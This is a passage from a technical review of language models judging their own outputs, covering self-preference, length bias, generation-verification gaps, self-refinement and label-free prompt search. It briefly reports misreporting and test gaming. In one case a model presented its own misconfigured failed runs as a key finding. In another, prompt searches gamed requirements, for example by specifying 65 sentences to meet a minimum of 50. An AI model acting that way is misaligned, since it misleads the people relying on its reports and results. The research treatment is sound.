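The result is limited evidence about self-written rubrics, because the models that wrote the rubrics were larger and stronger than the one in training, which could benefit from what they knew. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, which may favour a model trained in the same way. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids this problem, rubric training beat training on plain marks by up to 7% in relative terms, much less than on HealthBench. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked less well than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what each question required.

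### Length and position

Judges tend to favour longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. But completeness can't explain an experiment they cite by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long responses kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. In the chatbot conversations of Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A judge like that would give the 400-word complaint letter little or no penalty for its length.

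The effect of position varies between judges. In early work, Zheng and colleagues found a preference for the first answer, but *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct biased comparisons, reports that some models prefer the last. Putting candidates in random order stops any one of them from benefiting consistently, but it doesn't recover the information about quality that is lost when a verdict depends on position.

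### Its own answer or the better one

A model that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. In the simplest self-play loop, the model writes all the candidates, so a uniform preference for its own text doesn't affect which one wins. The preference matters when a loop compares the model's candidates with text by people or other models, and when the judge decides whether an answer passes a test.

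Ansari and colleagues separate bias from quality by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges favoured their own answers even when they weren't told which model had written each one. Revealing this reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the retested questions.

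A simple win rate would have been a misleading measure of a model's bias toward its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the competing one in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers best overall. Their average rank for its answers was about 2, so its measured bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum possible. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer only 18.8% of the time, but it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. However, the other judges' rankings are only a proxy for medical quality, and the physicians' review was still incomplete. A model might also apply a defensible standard that its own answers happen to meet.

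Pombal and colleagues avoid relying on other judges by using tasks that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They take the answers that fail and compare how often the judge wrongly accepts them:

ratio = false-positive rate on its own answers / average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts, but its ratio was about 20 because it was far more likely to make an error when judging its own failed code. On a test of following simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. In a further test of judging formats, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or single scores. A panel of judges from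 different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and using outside models means the loop is no longer pure self-play.

A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. In a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of its vote on average, but it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more, so it showed no self-preference on this measure. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an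 average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Uncertainty can't explain everything that Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked at random would move weak answers up towards the middle and strong ones down. This could explain the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last overall. But GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, even though they came second overall.

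*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Roytburg and colleagues' corrected figures for one set of open-ended requests fit this pattern. Self-preference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 9.2 for the 14-billion version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. But some models underrate their own answers, and *UDA* reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

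Models can also misread their own results in professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a misreading from the previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge with the same misunderstanding could give the report a high mark for that finding.

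A judge can show a bias related to self-preference even when every candidate comes from the same model. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges rate text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judge can easily predict, more highly than people do. A judge with this bias will favour whichever of the four complaint letters is closest to how the model usually writes, and training on that verdict will make the next batch even more predictable.

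## Measuring whether models judge better than they write

A judge that favours long or familiar answers can still pick answers that are better than the generator's average, as long as quality also affects its scores. To test this, researchers ask a model to judge many of its own answers to questions that can be checked externally, usually against a known answer. They then compare the answers it prefers with the full set. Two early studies of this kind seemed to contradict each other, but their measurements differed less than their conclusions.

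### The gap and how to calculate it

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the rise in average quality when a program filters or reweights a model's answers by a judge's scores:

gap = average quality after filtering − average quality before filtering.

Their example is a word problem in which Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. A model writes five answers, three of which are $10 and the other two $6 and $8. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 one, and rejects the rest. Accuracy is 3/5, or 60%, among all five answers and 2/3, or 66.7%, among the accepted ones. The gap is 6.7 points, even though the judge got two of its five verdicts wrong.

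This number is hard to compare between models. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain one point at most, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves:

relative gap = (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before).

They calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results. In the babysitting example, it is 6.7/40, or 16.7%. The same definitions work for complaint letters if people supply the quality scores. If readers give eight letters an average of 5 out of 10, and the four letters the judge prefers average 6, the gap is 1 point and the relative gap is 1/5, or 20%.

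Measuring the gap involves no training, so it separates the judge's contribution from the effect of the update. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead, because the model may score higher simply by learning the answer format a benchmark requires.

### When filtering helps

Suppose a share *a* of the answers to a question is correct. The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Of all the answers, it accepts a × TPR that are correct and (1 − a) × FPR that are wrong, so

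accuracy after filtering = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

In the babysitting example, a is 0.6, the true-positive rate is 2/3 and the false-positive rate is 1/2, which gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 66.7%. Subtracting the original accuracy from the formula gives

gap = a(1 − a)(TPR − FPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

The denominator is the share of answers the judge accepts, so it is positive whenever the judge accepts any. If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, filtering therefore helps exactly when the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate. The difference between the two rates is the judge's *discrimination*.

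The judge can therefore be useful even if it is a worse solver than the generator, and even if its verdicts are less accurate than the generator's answers. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 50% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Only 52% of the judge's verdicts are right, but keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 80% to 83.3%. A judge that accepts everything gives the right verdict 80% of the time but leaves accuracy at 80%.

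False positives matter most when correct answers are rare. If 10% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those, reducing its false-positive rate from 30% to 10% raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 25% to 50%. If none of the answers is correct, even a perfect judge cannot raise that share.

Song and colleagues give a similar condition for graded quality, such as readers' ratings of letters. The gap is positive if the filter tends to give better answers more weight than worse answers to the same question.

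The restriction to the same question is important. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and a judge accepts 90% of answers to the easy question and 10% of answers to the hard one, whether or not they are correct. Pooling both questions gives a true-positive rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 18%. The formula then predicts that filtering will raise accuracy from 50% to 82%, but accuracy on each question does not change.

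Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the gap *verifier gain*. They calculate it from pooled rates, so they checked it against real filtering. They paired each of 12 models as generator with each of the 12 as judge, and had the generator try until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

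### One round of filtering on mathematics

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and collected one verdict on each answer. Their main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They used *base* versions of Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later fine-tuning that produces an assistant.

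The models with the least training gained almost nothing from written marks. Llama-2 7B answered 11.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and filtering by its marks out of 10 raised that by 0.25 points. Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, and suggest that judging requires a minimum of skill in reasoning and following instructions. But their full results show that the smallest Qwen-2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 4.6 points when the program kept the answers to each question that had the highest probability of the verdict "Correct". It lost 6.6 points when the program kept every answer for which that probability was above 0.8.

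For larger models, filtering by written critiques usually raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" could add more but was less reliable. With one cutoff, it raised accuracy by 7.4 points for the 7B version of Qwen-1.5 but lowered it by 5.6 for the 14B version. The two methods often selected different answers, and keeping only answers that passed both filters generally raised accuracy further.

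The absolute gap showed no clear trend with model size. Between the 1.5B and 72B versions of Qwen-2, the gap from written marks fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points, while accuracy rose from 49% to 82%, leaving less room for improvement. The relative gap rose from 10.0% to 14.3%. Song and colleagues found similar growth in other families and conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, the main stage of training, so each doubling of that computation would add about the same amount. The evidence comes from only a few models per family, and the pattern disappeared in the fine-tuned chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5.

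They also had models judge each other. This table shows how many points each Qwen-2 judge added to each Qwen-2 generator on GSM8K, using the probability of "Correct":

| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The 72B judge raises the smallest generator's score by 24.9 points, while the smallest judge lowers the 72B generator's score by 4.1. Larger judges generally help more, and the strongest generator gains least because its errors are harder to detect. The smallest judge still adds 4.9 points to the 7B generator's score, even though the judge solves only 26% of these problems itself and the 7B model solves 76%. The method of judging also matters, because the same pair loses 1.4 points when the judge gives written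 marks.

Only the diagonal of the table shows self-play, with gains of 2.4 to 5.3 points. The much larger numbers in the upper right come from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Sudoku grids and basketball scores

Models should judge Sudoku better than they solve it, since checking a grid is easier than filling it. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 small puzzles on 4×4 grids. The 72B version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17.0 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Some large models also failed to gain, and Llama-3 70B lost 0.8 points. Even a short checking procedure only helps a model that can carry it out reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku, though they proposed this only after seeing the results.

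For trivia, Song and colleagues expected no gap, because checking a fact seems to require the same knowledge as recalling it. The Qwen-2 models answered 6.5% to 41.5% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. In other model families, filtering sometimes reduced accuracy by a point or two.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that recognising a fact can be much easier than recalling it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models on sentences stating them. The models generally learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it in answer to a question. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. When later training replaced an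 answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both as true.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar difference in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When they asked it for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the true scores they proposed and rejected 88% of the false ones. At those rates, the filtering formula predicts a rise in accuracy from 50% to 87%.

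That prediction doesn't carry over to self-play, because the researchers supplied the false scores. In self-play, the wrong answers are ones the model gave enough probability to write, so they may be much harder for it to reject. The choice of wrong answer mattered when Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given rank on the music charts in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The study did not test best-of-N, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found on trivia.

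It does support the idea that a model can have knowledge it rarely uses, such as the 30-day limit on refunds. But if all eight complaint letters demand a refund, the judge has no correct letter to choose. The knowledge can then help only through a critique or a better prompt.

Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to accuracy at either recall or recognition, so the gap between them remained. But it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements, which raises both rates in the filtering formula.

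### Picking one answer out of four

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about self-judging. They had each of 14 models write four answers to each question. The model then saw all four in a single prompt and replied with the number of the one it judged best. They compared that answer's score with the score of one drawn at random from the same four.

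The four tests were GSM8K, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended requests that GPT-4 scored out of 10. In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing an answer was not significantly better than drawing one at random. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. Many of the other differences were negative, and on trivia Llama-2 7B lost 16.9 points by choosing.

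A low sampling temperature could explain such results, since it leaves the judge little to choose between. Jiang and colleagues do describe their temperature as low, but it was 0.7, the same as in the experiments of Song and colleagues. The two studies also share five base models and the GSM8K test, so their gains in points can be compared directly:

| Model | Picking one of four (Jiang and colleagues) | Filtering by marks out of 10 (Song and colleagues) | Filtering by probability of "Correct" (Song and colleagues) |
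|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Both studies found small gains for the two 70B models. Their real disagreement is over the smaller models, especially Llama-3 8B.

Part of the difference may come from the multiple-choice format. The judge has to follow four solutions in one long prompt and return a valid number. When it didn't return one, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst candidate. This usually happened less than 5% of the time, but it could lower the score of a model that is right on 44% of problems by up to two points, about as much as the disputed gains. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results changed little when the models scored each answer separately. Adding more worked examples to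 the prompt turned a 2.8-point loss on GSM8K into a 0.1-point gain for the chat version of Llama-2 7B, but it didn't help the 13B version.

Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points on 1,319 problems, but a gain at least that large would appear about 12% of the time even if choosing had no real effect (p = 0.12). The gain would have had to be roughly three points to pass the usual 5% threshold. Most of the gaps that Song and colleagues measured with written marks are smaller than that, and the team could measure those gaps more precisely because it averaged over 128 answers per question. So the 54 results without a significant advantage are weak evidence that no advantage exists, but better evidence that any advantage was small. That is enough to cast doubt on claims that these models could improve a great deal by their own judgement.

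In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the models' wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong answers to mathematics problems by 100. The models then chose much better, and on trivia they were far better at choosing answers than at generating them. Like the chart experiment, this suggests that models struggle to reject their own mistakes because the mistakes are plausible.

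Some training methods also require something easier than picking the single best answer. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordering such a pair correctly is easier.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones tended to do better. GPT-4 gained between 0.2 and 1.7 points on the three tests used to evaluate it. If that trend had continued, current models would be noticeably better judges of their own work.

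### Models that already check their work

The trend did not continue in a simple way. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks that covered mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku and factual knowledge. The models included Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are *reasoning models*, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These solved more problems than the older families but gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, whereas Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 gained more.

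Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models check their own work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. They searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. These results don't prove the explanation, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, and the model families also differ in other ways.

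In both Qwen families, reasoning training also made models reject fewer of their own correct answers but accept more of their own wrong ones. The second effect outweighed the first, so the gain from self-judging fell. An answer that is still wrong after a long chain of reasoning may look convincing to a judge that reasons in the same way. Lu and colleagues compared different models and similarly found that judges accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the generator's.

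The same reasoning models were good judges of other model families' answers. Reasoning training had made them better at detecting errors in those answers but not in their own, so a judge from another family offers more improvement than self-play does.

The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain why these results appear to conflict with the growing relative gap that Song and colleagues observed. Song and colleagues used base models and divided each gain by the improvement still possible. Lu and colleagues used mostly fine-tuned models and reported gains in percentage points, which shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The strongest models may have gained little partly because they had little room left to improve.

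Consistent with what Song and colleagues had found, judging helped more on mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than on tests of factual or scientific knowledge, although the gains from self-judging were small throughout.

### Judging stories

Few measurements cover writing, because measuring the gap between how well a model judges and how well it writes requires an independent standard of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on short fiction. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then served as the standard of quality.

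GPT-5.2 preferred the self-selected stories to single draws more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the 8B model. For comparison, a perfect judge's pick from N stories would beat a fresh story from the same generator N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 stories is equally likely to be the best. That is 67% for two candidates and 89% for eight. A random pick would win 50% of the time.

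This is a weaker test than a known answer, because GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 may share preferences that readers don't, such as for predictable prose, and these would count as good judgement. But after Motwani and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own comparisons, three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Its verdicts must therefore have contained some information about what readers like, at least with the rubric the researchers supplied. Human judgement is also an imprecise standard for fiction. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which expert readers' agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

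This result is surprising because Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when Qwen3 models judged their own answers to questions with known solutions. A model solving an equation can notice a contradiction and correct it before answering, but a story can be dull without containing a contradiction, and its weakness may only show beside a better story. Lu and colleagues also asked whether a single answer was correct, while Motwani and colleagues asked which of two stories was better. Either difference could explain the gain that Motwani and colleagues found.

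## Improving the prompt before changing the model

A model that can judge which of its stories is better can use that ability without further training. It can critique and revise a draft, or revise the prompt so that every later draft starts out better. Neither method changes the weights, so a bad revision is easy to undo.

### Revising one draft

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, then criticise and revise it up to four times. Each revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The critique prompt included sample critiques that identified a phrase to change and suggested how to change it.

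The gains were large on tasks where a first draft tends to miss something. When the models had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. In dialogue, a GPT-4 judge picked GPT-4's revised replies over its first attempts 74.6% of the time. The judge's choices on this task had a 71% correlation with human choices. Specific critiques also worked better than generic ones. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

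On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques were the problem, since ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers. Gains exceeded 5 points when an external source identified the wrong answers for the model. Repeated revision can also raise the scores a model gives its own drafts without a matching rise in quality, which *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes as score inflation.

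Revising a draft, like best-of-N, helps only the customer who asked for it. Three revisions of a complaint letter take seven calls to the model, one for the first draft and two for each revision. If the same fault keeps appearing in the critiques, a line in the prompt can prevent it in every letter, though it gives the model a few more words to process each time.

### A prompt search without answers

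To find such a line automatically, a program needs some way to tell whether a new prompt is better than the old one. Most earlier methods tested prompts on questions with known answers. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, replaced the answers with a judge's comparisons. Their search works as follows:

1. A model answers three sample questions using a simple starting prompt.
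2. An optimiser, which is also a language model, reads the best prompt so far and the answers it produced. It describes their faults and writes a different prompt.
3. The first model answers the same three questions using the new prompt.
4. A judge compares the new answers with the old ones, four times in random order.
5. If the new answers win, the new prompt replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it and returns to step 2.

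Each round takes eight calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer the questions and four to compare the results, so ten rounds take about 80. Running the search and then drafting each of 1,000 complaint letters once would take 1,080 calls, compared with 7,000 for revising each letter three times.

If the only sample question is the washing machine letter, the optimiser may write a prompt that suits washing machines but few other topics. With too many samples, the judge has to compare a lot of text at once. Xiang and colleagues found that three samples was the best compromise.

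In tests of the method on five benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics and political fact-checking, GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers. Its average score was 61.6 with no special prompt, 65.0 with the best standard prompting technique and 66.9 after the search. The best competing search scored 66.6 but needed labelled answers and cost $4.51 per benchmark, against $0.15 for the search with a judge. The judge's comparisons were about as effective as labels at a thirtieth of the price, though the 0.3-point difference is too small to show that they work better.

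The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts in this main experiment, so it was not pure self-play. In another test, on questions about following directions, GPT-4o-mini took all three roles and scored 97.8, against 97.2 when Claude wrote the prompts and 91.3 with no special prompt. A model can evidently improve its own prompt, although this was one task, and the model already did well on it without a special prompt.

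### How much a weak judge slows the search

Xiang and colleagues' search drops a prompt as soon as it loses, so one bad verdict can eliminate a good prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a pool of prompts and a record of every comparison. If one prompt has beaten another three times and lost once, the program uses a range of estimates for its chance of beating the other, with an average of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. It chooses the next pair by drawing random values from these ranges, which directs most comparisons to prompts that may be the best but don't yet have a clear record. Every few rounds, it adds a rewritten version of the current leader to the pool.

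Llama-3.3-70B both wrote the prompts and judged their outputs. The method beat every other method that used no labels on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a logic task called Web of Lies, for example, it reached 94.2%, against 86.1% for the next best. But on two of the other three tasks, the winning prompt did slightly worse than no added prompt.

Much depends on how well the judge can identify the right answer. Suppose prompt A leads to the right answer on a share *a* of the questions and prompt B on a share *b*. When exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability *q*. If the judge favours neither prompt on the remaining questions, then

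A's share of wins − B's share of wins = (2q − 1)(a − b).

Wu and colleagues found that when two prompts gave different answers, their judge picked the right one 89% of the time on a task of tracking seven objects as people swap them, but only 59% of the time on a task about geometric shapes. With those values for *q*, a 10-point difference in accuracy between two prompts becomes a 7.8-point lead on the tracking task and a 1.8-point lead on the geometry task. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the geometry task needs about 19 times as many.

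The experiments show the same pattern. A perfect judge found the best of 20 prompts by the fourth round. With Llama as judge, the leading prompt rose to second place on the tracking task but stayed between sixth and eighth on the geometry task. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the judge's accuracy on geometry to 87%, but the model was then no longer judging its own work.

More comparisons can average out the judge's random errors but not its consistent biases. If the judge consistently prefers firm complaint letters, more comparisons will make the program more certain of a prompt that produces firm letters, including ones that are wrong about the law. The wording of the judge's instructions can reduce some biases. *UPA* (2026), another search without labels, warns the judge not to "blindly favor the first response". In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop et al. (2026) study how the same kind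 of search can rewrite the judge's own prompt.

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a search for better prompts has no labels. GPT-4o answered questions from nine reasoning tasks, while GPT-5 compared the answers and rewrote the losing prompts. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a plain prompt, 83.9% after a search without labelled training examples and 87.5% after a search with them. Most of the loss came from three tasks. On one of these, which tested ambiguous pronouns, accuracy was 67.7% without labels and 81.8% with them, and giving the search more unlabelled examples didn't help.

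Such a search is limited both by the judge and by the optimiser, the model that writes new prompts for the judge to choose from. In a separate test of following detailed instructions, Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o in both roles. Upgrading the optimiser to GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, while upgrading the judge improved it by 6.1%. A model that improves its own prompt is also the optimiser, so it can't gain from using a stronger one.

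Searches also find prompts that pass a test without serving its purpose. One rewritten prompt, for instance, specified exactly 65 sentences to meet a requirement of at least 50. A GPT-4.1 judge flagged such tricks in 37% of the prompts from *PrefPO* and 86% of those from TextGrad, an older method. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. People can at least read a prompt and delete such a trick, which they can't do with a model's weights.

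### Rewriting from a diagnosis

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimiser more information than a verdict on which of two answers is better, since that verdict doesn't show what went wrong with the worse one. The program runs a prompt on a few training examples and records the model's reasoning, its outputs, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria. A language model then identifies which instructions caused the failures and rewrites them. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, the program adds it to a pool of prompts and tests it on a larger set.

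The score comes from an external check, such as a known answer, a unit test or a rubric supplied with the task. If the model's written diagnosis attributes a failure to the wrong instruction, the new prompt probably won't raise the score, and the program will drop it. A search that relied on the model's own verdicts could accept the new prompt because of the same error that produced it.

A judge using a consumer lawyer's rubric would mark down a complaint letter that demands an automatic refund 35 days after purchase. The optimiser could use that feedback to write an instruction to count the days since purchase and, after 30, ask for a repair or replacement.

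The program keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and picks one of these at random to rewrite. A prompt that handles late deliveries unusually well can therefore be kept even if it does poorly on faulty goods, and a later version may combine its strengths with another's. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always rewrote the prompt with the highest average score.

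Agrawal and colleagues raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9 by improving the prompts, using about 3,900 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning on the weights reached 48.9 with 24,000 attempts. But reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, with 38.0% against 32.0%, so a better prompt can't always replace training.

### From the prompt into the weights

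A prompt search and fine-tuning can also work in sequence. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, call their version BetterTogether. One of their tests was HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. A program had the model write two search queries and then an answer. The full sequence has four steps:

1. **Optimise the prompt.** The model attempts some training questions. The program keeps the attempts that end in a correct answer, tries small sets of them as worked examples in the prompt, and chooses the set that gives the highest accuracy on other questions.
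2. **Collect successful outputs.** The model attempts all the training questions with the optimised prompt, and the program again keeps the attempts with correct answers.
3. **Fine-tune with the plain prompt.** The program replaces the optimised prompt in each successful attempt with the original plain one, and fine-tunes the model on the result.
4. **Optimise the prompt again.** The fine-tuned model may benefit from different examples, so the program repeats the first step.

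BetterTogether selects outputs using labelled answers rather than a judge model. The model generates all its own worked examples and training data, so it teaches itself in that sense.

The third step moves the prompt's benefit into the weights. In symbols, fine-tuning raises the sum of

log p(output | plain prompt, request)

over correct outputs that the model wrote with the optimised prompt. Suppose 20% of its complaint letters state a remedy under a plain prompt, and 90% do so when the prompt asks for one. If developers left that instruction in the training data, the model would have little to learn, because it already writes such letters when told to. With the instruction removed, the model has to produce the remedy from the request alone. Training then pushes the 20% towards 90%, and the developers may no longer need the instruction.

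The table shows percent accuracy for three of the nine combinations of model and task that Soylu and colleagues tested. GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems, and Iris is a classic task of identifying iris species from measurements.

| Steps | Mistral-7B, HotPotQA | Mistral-7B, Iris | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 17.2 | 26.0 | 72.7 |
| Prompt | 33.8 | 57.3 | 77.9 |
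| Weights | 22.9 | 29.3 | 75.1 |
| Prompt, prompt | 33.8 | 59.3 | 77.6 |
| Weights, weights | 24.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Prompt, weights | 36.3 | 30.7 | 77.6 |
| Weights, prompt | 33.0 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| Prompt, weights, prompt | 37.6 | 52.7 | 77.0 |

On HotPotQA, most of Mistral's gain came from optimising the prompt alone. Fine-tuning first added much less, partly because the plain prompt produced few correct attempts to train on. If accuracy on the 1,000 training questions was similar to accuracy on the test, the plain prompt produced about 170 correct attempts and the optimised one about 340. Fine-tuning after the prompt search raised accuracy to 36.3%, and a second prompt search added 1.3 points.

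Combining prompt and weight optimisation gave the best result in seven of the nine cases. The two exceptions were Llama-3-8B on HotPotQA and Iris, where prompt optimisation alone did best. No single order of steps was best in every case, and Soylu and colleagues say they don't yet understand why both kinds of step are important.

On Iris, fine-tuning after the prompt search reduced Mistral's accuracy from 57.3% to 30.7%, and the other two models lost about 30 points or more. A second prompt search recovered most or all of the loss. The worked examples may have helped the models compare one flower's measurements with another's, which they couldn't learn to do from 50 or fewer training examples alone.

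Llama-3-8B improved from 72.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K after one round of fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, then fell to 44.1% after a second round. Each figure is an average of three runs. A single failed run can't explain the fall, because two runs at 75% and one at zero would still average 50%. Every solution in the training data ended in the right answer, so fine-tuning can make a model worse even when answers are checked reliably.

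### Keeping the prompt during training

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuning step with reinforcement learning. They first optimised the prompt, then trained the weights with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization adapted to programs that call a model several times. They kept the optimised prompt in place throughout, so the final system still needed it.

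Across two models and three tasks, the average score was 66.3 with the plain prompt, 70.0 after prompt optimisation, 71.2 after training the weights and 73.4 after both in sequence. Prompt optimisation averaged 1.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor, while training the weights averaged 18.7 hours on two of them. Prompt optimisation therefore gave about three-quarters of the gain from training the weights, in roughly a twenty-seventh of the processor time.

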